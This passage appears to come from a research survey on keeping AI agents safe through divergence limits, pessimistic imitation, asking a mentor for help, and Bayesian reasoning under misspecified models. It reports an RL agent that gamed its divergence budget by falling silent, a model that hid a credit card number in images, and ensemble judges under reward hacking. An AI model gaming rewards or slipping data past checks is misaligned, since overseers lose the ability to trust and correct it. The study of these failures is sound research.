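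With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more turns. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used very little more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

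The team then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget, which halves the average divergence per token. Empty replies became more common with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, because the average per token can be low even when the agent makes a single early switch to a completely different way of behaving.

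They argue that even the lower cap allowed behaviour that people would hardly ever show. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a plausible guess, but they didn't measure how often real teachers do this.

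Cohen and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning can exploit a predictive model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, even under a fairly tight limit. They don't regard the experiment as confirming the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and both it and the training method were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The theorem also relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for a different reason, so the experiment didn't test this step. The agent also switched near the start of the conversation rather than waiting for an unprecedented event. They consider the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

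### Using the pessimistic imitator as the base

The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the 2021 imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of the policies it keeps assigns, instead of the average. As long as the true mentor policy is among those kept, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so capping divergence from the imitator also caps divergence from the mentor.

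In the example with A and B, suppose A is the true policy and the agent always takes action 2. Its divergence from the mentor is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. Measured against the average of all three policies, the divergence is only 1.33 nats, but measured against the lowest probability, it is again 1.61 nats. In the teaching experiment, if even one of the kept policies gave zero probability to the teacher staying silent, no finite divergence budget would allow silence.

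The agent may then have no acceptable action. If the kept policies disagree completely, at least one of them gives each action zero probability, which puts every action beyond any finite budget. The agent must therefore be able to refuse to act, ideally by deferring to a human. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero utility to any future that such a refusal cuts short, which encourages the agent to act whenever its budget allows. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could keep the agent well below the best possible performance.

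### What a computable version would need

Part of this is easy to compute with language models, because they already give a probability to every possible next token. For each token, a program can take the lowest probability that any of several models gives it. One minus the sum of these lowest probabilities is then the chance of querying a person. This takes roughly as much computation as running all the models.

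The number of queries could be a problem, because small disagreements add up over a long text. Suppose the models leave an average of 2% of the probability unclaimed at each token. Over 256 tokens, the imitator would query a person about five times, and would finish the text without a query only about 0.6% of the time. A practical version would probably have to ask about whole sentences or decisions, for which probabilities are harder to compare.

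Finding the right set of models is harder still. For the guarantee to hold, the set must include the mentor's true policy, or at least the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action must never exceed the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues call finding such a set an open problem. They think an ensemble might be a step toward one, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

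Nobody appears to have published a language-model version of the imitator in 2025 or 2026. A first test could repeat the teaching experiment with several base models trained on different text, and measure how often the teacher falls silent and how often it asks for help.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the method most similar to the imitator that researchers have run. Consensus sampling is designed to combine models when some of them may be malicious. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models were to produce it. In its most cautious useful setting, it returns each response with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and otherwise abstains. With policies A, B and C, it would return action 1 with probability 0.1 and action 2 with probability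 0.2, and abstain with probability 0.7, just as the imitator queries. In this setting, it is no more likely to give an unsafe response than the safest model is. Unlike the imitator, it has no posterior and no mentor, so it doesn't learn which models to trust.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on the image model Janus-Pro-7B, in a less cautious setting that assumes two of three sources are safe. One source hid a credit card number in its images, and the other two generated ordinary images. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. With one attempt per prompt, consensus sampling abstained on 37% of 30 prompts and never returned an image with a hidden number. With up to four attempts, it never abstained and still returned no such image. With only 30 prompts, the true leak rate could still be as high as 12%.

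The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the third assigned zero probability to every image except its own. Separately trained language models may agree very little even when all of them are harmless, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When it has rejected every candidate, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the best-rated rejected candidates. A pessimistic imitator would ask its mentor instead.

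Robotics researchers build imitators that ask for help, but with different rules. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes an earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, that trains several policies and treats a situation as safe if their actions vary little and the average action is close to the expert's. This requires the expert to supply an action at every step. A single policy that differs from the rest also has little effect on the measured spread. If 99 policies steer straight ahead and one steers 30 degrees to the left, the standard deviation is only about 3 degrees, so a threshold of 5 degrees wouldn't trigger a query. The minimum rule would always query here, provided it kept the policy that steers left.

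*TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists several other triggers now in use, including classifiers that predict danger and signals from the training loss of the robot's own policy. It also notes that researchers have rarely studied when the expert should take over as a separate question. The imitator's theorems do not address this question, because they assume that the mentor can choose the very next action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees of a different kind for learners that generalise between similar situations instead of working through a list of policies.

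## Asking for help with learnable policy classes and in CoinRun

Most of the guarantees so far began as theorems about very large classes of worlds or policies, which builders then tried to shrink. A separate line of work starts with small classes and keeps the mentor and the traps, but uses standard tools of learning theory, such as short lists of hypotheses and distances between situations. Its assumptions are stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, and they allow explicit rates.

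The rates concern regret, which is the reward some reference policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collects. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step goes to 0.

### Delegating to an adviser

A simple example shows why the agent needs help. In one possible world, the first action gives a reward of 1 every time, and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart has to guess, and in one of them it loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

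Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent delegate any decision to an adviser. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. There are finitely many states and actions, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent knows the reward in each state. Under every hypothesis, the adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

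- It never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed ε.

The adviser can therefore be quite incompetent. If ε is 1%, its actions can be useless on nearly every step, as long as they are safe.

The agent starts by giving all the hypotheses equal weight, and removes any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. It chooses actions by Thompson sampling, acting on one hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the adviser.

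Suppose the agent reaches a fork. Under one hypothesis the left path is a trap, and under the other the right path is. The agent can't be sure that either path is safe, so it delegates to the adviser. If the adviser goes left, the agent can rule out the first hypothesis, under which the adviser would never do that. The agent can take the left path by itself from then on. Mentee, the agent tested among traps in AIXIjs, couldn't draw this conclusion.

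By the supermartingale argument, the agent removes the true hypothesis with probability at most ηN. If the true hypothesis remains, the agent only takes actions that the real adviser might take. It would avoid flooding the flat downstairs even if a flood didn't reduce its reward, provided the adviser would never cause one. The general imitator offers the same protection, but Kosoy's agent also pursues reward, so it can do much better than its adviser.

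With a discount factor of γ, the agent effectively plans over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on its regret, as a share of the maximum possible reward, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Except with a small probability, the number of delegations grows as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, this regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The regret compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, so falling into a trap counts in full, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's performance result.

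The bound becomes useful only over very long horizons. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 10%, and a recoverable mistake loses the agent about one step's reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the horizon would have to be about 550 billion steps for the bound on lost reward to fall to 10%. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon would have to be about three trillion times longer.

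### Learning from similar situations

A finite list of states is unrealistic for an agent that rarely sees the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses neither a finite list of states nor a posterior over worlds. At each step, the agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space that describes its situation, and then acts or asks the mentor. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

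A product is a much stricter goal than a good average, because small risks add up over many steps, as they did for the guardrails. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

To learn about new situations, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor would take action a in situation x′, then taking a in situation x is riskier than doing what the mentor would do in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, situations have to be described in a way that puts the two spots far apart.

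This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose query rate goes to 0, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To construct such a problem, they draw inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divide this range into equal sections. Each section has its own safe action. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by querying in one.

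Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. Each wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that makes 1,000 queries has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong half the time, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

### When a policy class is learnable

The agent can't succeed in this example because the mentor could be following any combination of actions across the sections. Learning theory has two standard measures of how varied a class of policies is, and both apply to policies that choose between two actions.

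The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a policy class is the largest number d for which there are d inputs that policies in the class can treat in all 2^d possible ways. For example, suppose each policy in a class brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than its own fixed distance. For one obstacle, some of these policies brake and others don't. But for two obstacles at different distances, no policy brakes for the farther one and ignores the nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000.

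The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force a learner to make. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, and the learner guesses which action is right for each. The opponent can then call the guess wrong, as long as some policy in the class still fits all the answers given so far. With 1,024 possible braking distances, the opponent can force ten mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. If the braking distance can be any real number, the opponent can do this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

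Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the mentor follows a policy from a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are random enough that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. This condition stops the opponent from repeatedly choosing the exact middle of the remaining range.

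Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives them equal weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it draws a policy in proportion to the weights and notes which action this policy would take.
4. It looks through the mentor's stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even this situation is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the new answer. If not, it takes the action.

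The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the danger of each one. If L is 2 and the distance limit is 0.001, ten mistakes raise the probability of catastrophe by at most about 2 percentage points. The algorithm uses a smaller distance limit for longer planned runs, so the total added risk goes to 0 as the planned length grows. The rate of queries also goes to 0.

### From avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward

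An agent could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the result and covers environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would avoid, its regret grows on every remaining step.

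The algorithm stays nearly the same. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. For the first part, it roughly treats reaching a state the mentor wouldn't have reached as the catastrophe. If the total probability of this is 3% over a million steps, with rewards of at most 1, the expected loss is at most 30,000, or 0.03 per step. The average loss per step goes to 0 as the number of steps grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible errors. But the agent never uses rewards, so nothing in the method helps it outdo its mentor.

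The number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, this gives the following query rates.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query over a million steps | Steps needed for this share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The bound on regret grows at the same rate. This is because the agent needs examples from the mentor throughout the space, and the number needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

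### What replaces the prior

The three approaches rely on different knowledge.

| | Pessimistic agent | Kosoy's agent | Distance-based agent of Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true of the world | It and its doctored copies are in the model class | It is one of N worlds with finitely many states | The mentor's actions carry over between similar situations |
| What must be true of the mentor | Its policy is in the class of mentor-models (for performance only) | It is always safe and sometimes optimal | Its policy is in a known, learnable class |
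| When the agent asks | Its own worst case is 0, or the mentor may do much better | The adviser might never take the action | No similar example supports the action, or at random |
| Standard of comparison | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The best policy, from the start | The mentor, from the start |
| Rate of convergence | None | Yes | Yes |

The distance-based agent doesn't need a prior weight for the truth, a value for β, or doctored copies of the world. But its safety depends on how situations are described, because the description determines which ones count as similar. In the earlier bridge example, if the description leaves out how many times the agent has crossed, the agent makes the fatal 51st crossing without asking, as the Q-learning agent might.

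The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen has a rate without any measure of similarity, but it relies on the universal mixture.

A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can only follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 and can be arbitrarily harmful. The policy's reward changes only gradually between similar inputs and is positive for the most familiar one. The agent follows the policy only within a trusted region around that input, and stops wherever experience shows that the policy does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to 0. If all the inputs are very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent can't find out whether the policy is safe without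 risking disaster.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

The experiments with trained neural networks test a simpler idea without using any of these algorithms. They train an agent in the usual way and have it ask for help when something seems unfamiliar.

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to test whether agents learn the right goal. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, but in a random place in the test levels. During testing, the trained agents often missed the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

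Trinh and colleagues trained such an agent on the original levels and a second network, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. When the agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the average reward at equal rates of asking for help.

They first tried five signals based on the agent's choice of action. The agent asked for help in these cases:

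- its most likely action had a low probability
- that action had a low logit (the network's raw score before it is converted into a probability)
- the action it had actually drawn had a low probability
- the drawn action had a low logit
- the probabilities were spread widely over the actions, as measured by their entropy.

The thresholds were based on confidence values from the training levels. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of those values, for instance, the agent asked for help on about 20% of steps.

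All five signals increased the average reward compared with no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked after its mistake. It ran past the coin without asking, reached the wall on the right, and asked repeatedly only after finding nothing there. This still helped, presumably because the expert could take the agent back to the coin, but asking this late would not help if the first mistake were fatal.

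Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar observations directly, using Deep SVDD. This method trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point, and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. It barely did better than the action-based signals when applied to the raw image, but it worked better on the agent's latent features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. With these features, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but they found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

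Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the signals based on actions. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests often come early in the level, before the agent has gone wrong.

To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two networks on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. An agent couldn't normally train this way, because the test levels are supposed to be unfamiliar to it. Both networks far outperformed all the other methods, and even the expert playing alone. The table shows how often the networks asked.

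| What the network sees | Asks when the coin is visible | Asks when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The network given the raw image asked for help when the coin appeared. The one given latent features asked near ledges, where the agent might otherwise jump over the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. In training, running to the right always led to the coin, so the agent could succeed without detecting it. If so, no signal based on those features could show that the coin had moved.

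### Nineteen more environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested whether other environments give similar results. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has three grid mazes from MiniGrid, eleven video games from Procgen (including CoinRun) and five robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. A novice network masters the training tasks and then faces different ones, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The experts are networks trained on the test tasks or, for the robot arm, hand-written programs.

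Each step with the expert subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step from the agent's reward. At α = 1, an agent that always defers to the expert therefore gets a total reward of about zero. The score combines the results for six values of α, so it doesn't show whether the agent asked for help before or after making mistakes.

The signals were again Deep SVDD and measures of the novice's confidence. The baselines were always using the expert, always using the novice, tossing a fair coin to choose between them, and asking at random with a tuned probability. The expert isn't available before the test, so Danesh and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the training tasks, with a deliberately weakened novice in place of the novice and the real novice in place of the expert. They left out environments in which they couldn't create a suitable weakened novice.

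They evaluated over 2,600 policies from 23 methods. No realistic method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Tuning the thresholds under the real test conditions helped little in most environments, with CoinRun one of two clear exceptions. Replacing the threshold rule with a network trained on the test tasks produced large improvements in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing one number with a threshold is too simple a rule. The trained networks usually did better, including in CoinRun, when they received the raw observation than when they received only the novice's features or action probabilities.

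Language models have had a similar problem. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested leading coding agents in April 2026. The agents solved 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that the instructions were ambiguous. Reinforcement learning can narrow this gap.

### Assumptions the trained agents don't meet

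In the distance-based theorem, an agent acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. The agents that rely on confidence don't check for similar examples. A CoinRun agent that is 95% sure it should run right passes a confidence test, even though no expert has shown it what to do when the coin is in the middle of the level.

Deep SVDD measures distance from the centre of the training observations, not from the nearest example by the mentor. It also ignores which action the agent is about to take. Local generalisation also fails with latent features. If the features leave out the coin, two screens that differ only in the coin's position have almost the same features, although the correct actions may differ.

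Raw images do contain the coin, but it takes up so few pixels that a new background changes the image far more than a moved coin does. A distance limit small enough to detect a moved coin would make the agent ask for help with nearly every new background. A CoinRun screen also has 12,288 dimensions (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), so the theorem's query rate would take about 10^24,578 steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

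The theorems also depend on the agent learning from the mentor's answers, but in both sets of experiments the agent's network stays fixed during testing. The agent can therefore get past one ledge with the mentor's help and still make a mistake at the next. How often it asks depends on the threshold and the difficulty of the levels, so there is no reason to expect it to ask less over time.

These tests are even further from the setting of Kosoy's theorem, because the agents have no list of hypotheses and the games have too many possible screens to treat each as a separate state. The CoinRun expert also breaks the condition that the adviser never enters a trap. Like most networks of its kind, it gives every action at least a tiny probability, including a jump into a monster. An agent that considered an action safe whenever the adviser might take it would therefore consider every action safe.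 A builder could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the cut-off would have to keep the expert's rare good moves while excluding its rare fatal ones.

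## How guarantees fail under wrong models, small ensembles and imperfect planning

The CoinRun agent couldn't detect that the coin had moved, probably because its network didn't represent the coin. An agent with an explicit list of world-models has the same weakness if no model on the list describes the danger it faces. Even if the list includes such a model, the agent may use a small ensemble that omits it, or overlook the danger when it plans.

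### When the truth is not on the list

A model class is misspecified if no model in it matches the process that generates the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data reduces the influence of a badly chosen prior but generally doesn't fix misspecification.

The posterior settles on whichever model predicts best, meaning the one with the smallest KL(truth, model), the same divergence that measured an agent's distance from a base policy. Berk proved this in 1966 for independent observations, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains. The divergence compares predictions only for what the agent observes, so a model that predicts everyday events well can beat one that includes a real danger.

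In an invented example, a lamp comes on 70% of the time, and pulling the lever next to it is fatal. The agent starts with two equally weighted models. In model A, the lamp comes on 60% of the time and the lever is harmless. In model B, the lamp comes on 90% of the time and the lever is fatal. Nobody has pulled the lever, so only the lamp affects the weights. A's divergence from the true lamp probability is 0.022 and B's is 0.154, so A gains weight relative to B. An agent with β = 0.999 drops B after about 53 typical observations, and each extra nine in β adds only about 17 more. If the lever were fatal in neither model, no β would protect the agent, even at the start.

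The proof for the realizable case relied on 1/w never rising on average, where w is the weight of the true model. Model B isn't true, so this doesn't apply to it, and its weight can shrink to zero. Its 1/w starts at 2 and has an expected value of 2.67 after one observation.

The posterior may also never settle. Suppose the lamp comes on half the time, and one model predicts 40% while the other predicts 60%. The models are equally wrong, so the posterior odds between them drift at random. After 10,000 observations, the odds usually favour one model by more than a billion to one, but they will eventually swing just as far the other way. If only the 40% model predicts that the lever is fatal, the agent will drop that model at some point, whatever β is. With β = 0.999999, there is an even chance that this happens within about 2,700 observations.

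An agent's own choices also affect which model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that choose the best strategy given their beliefs, and whose beliefs best fit the data that strategy produces. For example, a driver might have two models, one with a 1% accident rate on all roads and one with a 10% rate on all roads, when the true rate is 1% on the main road and 10% on the mountain road. After 200 trips on the main road with two accidents, the odds favour the first model by about 1.6 million to one, so even a driver with β = 0.99999 considers the mountain road safe. About 100 trips on the mountain road, with ten accidents, would make the odds even again. The driver might then return to the main road and start the cycle over. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) allows for outcomes like this, in which the agent's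 actions never converge.

### When Bayes' rule misses the best model

Berk's result depends on technical conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual conditions are not enough. If the model class is infinite, the posterior may never concentrate on the best model in it.

Grünwald and Langford prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels. One good classifier is wrong on, say, 20% of examples. Infinitely many bad ones are each wrong on 35%, because they get the easy 30% of examples right and guess on the rest. After 100 examples, one of the first 2^70 or so bad classifiers has probably guessed all 70 hard labels correctly. Its prior weight is roughly 2^(−70), since the prior shrinks slowly along the list.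 The good classifier has made about 20 mistakes, so it gives the labels a probability of about 2^(−72). The learner therefore favors the lucky classifier, although it will be wrong on 35% of new examples.

More data doesn't help, because there is always another lucky classifier further down the list. The Bayesian error rate can exceed the best available one by nearly 16 percentage points. The class is misspecified because each model assumes that its classifier is equally likely to err on every input. Grünwald and Langford note that this kind of failure requires an infinite VC dimension, so it can't happen with a finite list.

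A large finite class can still mislead an agent for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested ordinary linear regression with 50 or 100 possible explanatory variables, of which only four mattered. The class contained the correct regression line, but its models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In the data, half the points had all their values at exactly zero, and the rest were noisier than the models assumed.

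Standard Bayesian inference favoured models with far too many variables and predicted badly. It eventually recovered, but needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise was constant, as the models assumed, it did very well with either number. So adding models to cover more dangers can make the posterior worse if all the models share a false assumption.

### Repairs for a wrong model class

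One common repair is to learn more slowly by raising each model's probability for the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before updating the weights. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with SafeBayes, which tries several values and picks the one for which a model drawn at random from the posterior would have best predicted each next data point. SafeBayes needed about twice as much data in their misspecified experiments as in their correctly specified ones, which is what one would hope for, since half the points in the misspecified experiments carried almost no information.

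Slower learning often seems useful. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) reports that SafeBayes chose a learning rate η below 1 for every real-world network in its tests. But *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin in which no η-selection method reliably solved severe misspecification.

Slower learning only delays the problem for a pessimistic agent. With η = 0.4, the agent in the first lamp example drops the fatal-lever model after about 131 observations instead of 53. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that if one model fits best, this slower learning rule converges to the same belief as Bayes' rule.

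The 2025 paper *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* introduces posteriors that settle on the weighted average of models that predicts best. In the lamp example, a weight of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B gives the lamp's true chance of 70%, since 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 90% = 70%. B, the fatal-lever model, would therefore keep a third of the weight, but only because its error about the lamp balances A's. If B gave the lamp a 50% chance, the best average would be A alone.

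A large difference between this posterior and the ordinary one can reveal that the models are wrong. In a seismic example from *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), the two were almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. An agent could call its mentor whenever the two posteriors differ. But comparing them wouldn't reveal a trap that has never affected the data.

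Another option is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis gives a set of possible probabilities, and the agent assumes the worst one in the set. In the first lamp example, the hypothesis "the lamp comes on 50% to 90% of the time, and the lever could do anything" is true, although models A and B are both false.

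In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of worst-case reasoning that Kosoy helped develop. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents on a problem designed to include uncertainty without known probabilities. However, such agents have an easier target, because they compete with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis instead of the best action in the real environment (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, 2026). The builder must also still leave the effect of the lever open, since a hypothesis that treats it as harmless excludes the danger just as before.

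### Doctored copies of wrong models

Doctored copies can protect an agent even if every model on its list is wrong. In the lamp example, suppose the builder adds a copy of model A that predicts no more reward once someone pulls the lever. The copy and A make the same predictions until someone pulls it, so their weights stay equal however badly A predicts the lamp.

This works for any finite list. Take N models and K events, and give each model one copy per event, all with equal prior weight. At any time, at least one model and its copies together hold 1/N of the total weight or more. Each of those copies whose event hasn't happened yet therefore holds at least 1/(N × (K + 1)). If β is at least

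1 − 1 / (N × (K + 1)),

the plausible set always contains a copy in which causing the event is worth nothing. The agent then avoids the event or defers to the mentor. This assumes only that real rewards stay above zero, that at least one model gives the history a positive probability, and that the agent plans exactly.

With ten models and nine events, β = 0.99 is enough. The earlier calculation for the same list gave 0.9995, with a 5% chance of failure, because it relied only on the copy of the true model, which can temporarily lose weight. Here a copy of any leading model is sufficient, so there is no chance of failure.

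The protection covers only events that are on the list and that the builder's program recognises. As before, the agent may reach a position where every action causes such an event, and a wrong model makes this harder to foresee. The copies do not help the agent collect reward.

### Small ensembles

Most practical systems can't keep a weight for every model, so they use an ensemble. Suppose a dangerous model has a posterior weight of 0.01. The probability that ten independent draws from the posterior all miss it is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. With 300 draws, the probability is about 0.05. If the weight were one in a million, reducing the probability to 0.05 would take about three million draws.

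Drawing a new ensemble for each decision doesn't solve this. An agent that draws 300 new models before each of 100 decisions has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous one at least once.

Trained networks aren't independent draws either. The members of a deep ensemble usually have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the effective number of voters when N votes have a pairwise correlation of ρ:

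N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, an average over 300 voters is less precise than an average over ten independent ones. The formula doesn't give the chance of missing a rare model. If the draws follow a beta-binomial distribution, a common way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes, 300 draws with the same correlation miss the dangerous model about 72% of the time.

### Do ensembles disagree where they are wrong?

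An ensemble's uncertainty often tracks its errors. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring a network's uncertainty, though their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated. In an image task in *RADMI* (2026), the ensemble's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.715 with its actual errors, compared with 0.543 for the next best method. That is useful for finding likely mistakes, but it leaves about half the variation in errors unexplained.

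The worst errors for a pessimistic agent are those that all members of its ensemble share. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble with highly correlated members shows little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that if J judges have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, and no other systematic differences, their expected disagreement is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J. With five judges and a correlation of 0.9, the expected disagreement is 0.08σ², while the expected squared error of their average is 0.92σ². The judges' scores can't reveal a shared error that varies from case to case without an outside reference or further assumptions. A mentor could provide that reference, but an agent that asks only when its ensemble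 disagrees won't ask about errors the whole ensemble shares.

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These results look better for an agent that asks for help whenever any member disagrees. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all the models were wrong on only 1.6%, so a single dissenting vote would have flagged at least 89% of the majority's errors. With 15 voters, though, there could be many false alarms. Rare catastrophes may also be harder than exam questions, since the models' training data may contain nothing like them.

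### Pessimistic ensembles in offline reinforcement learning

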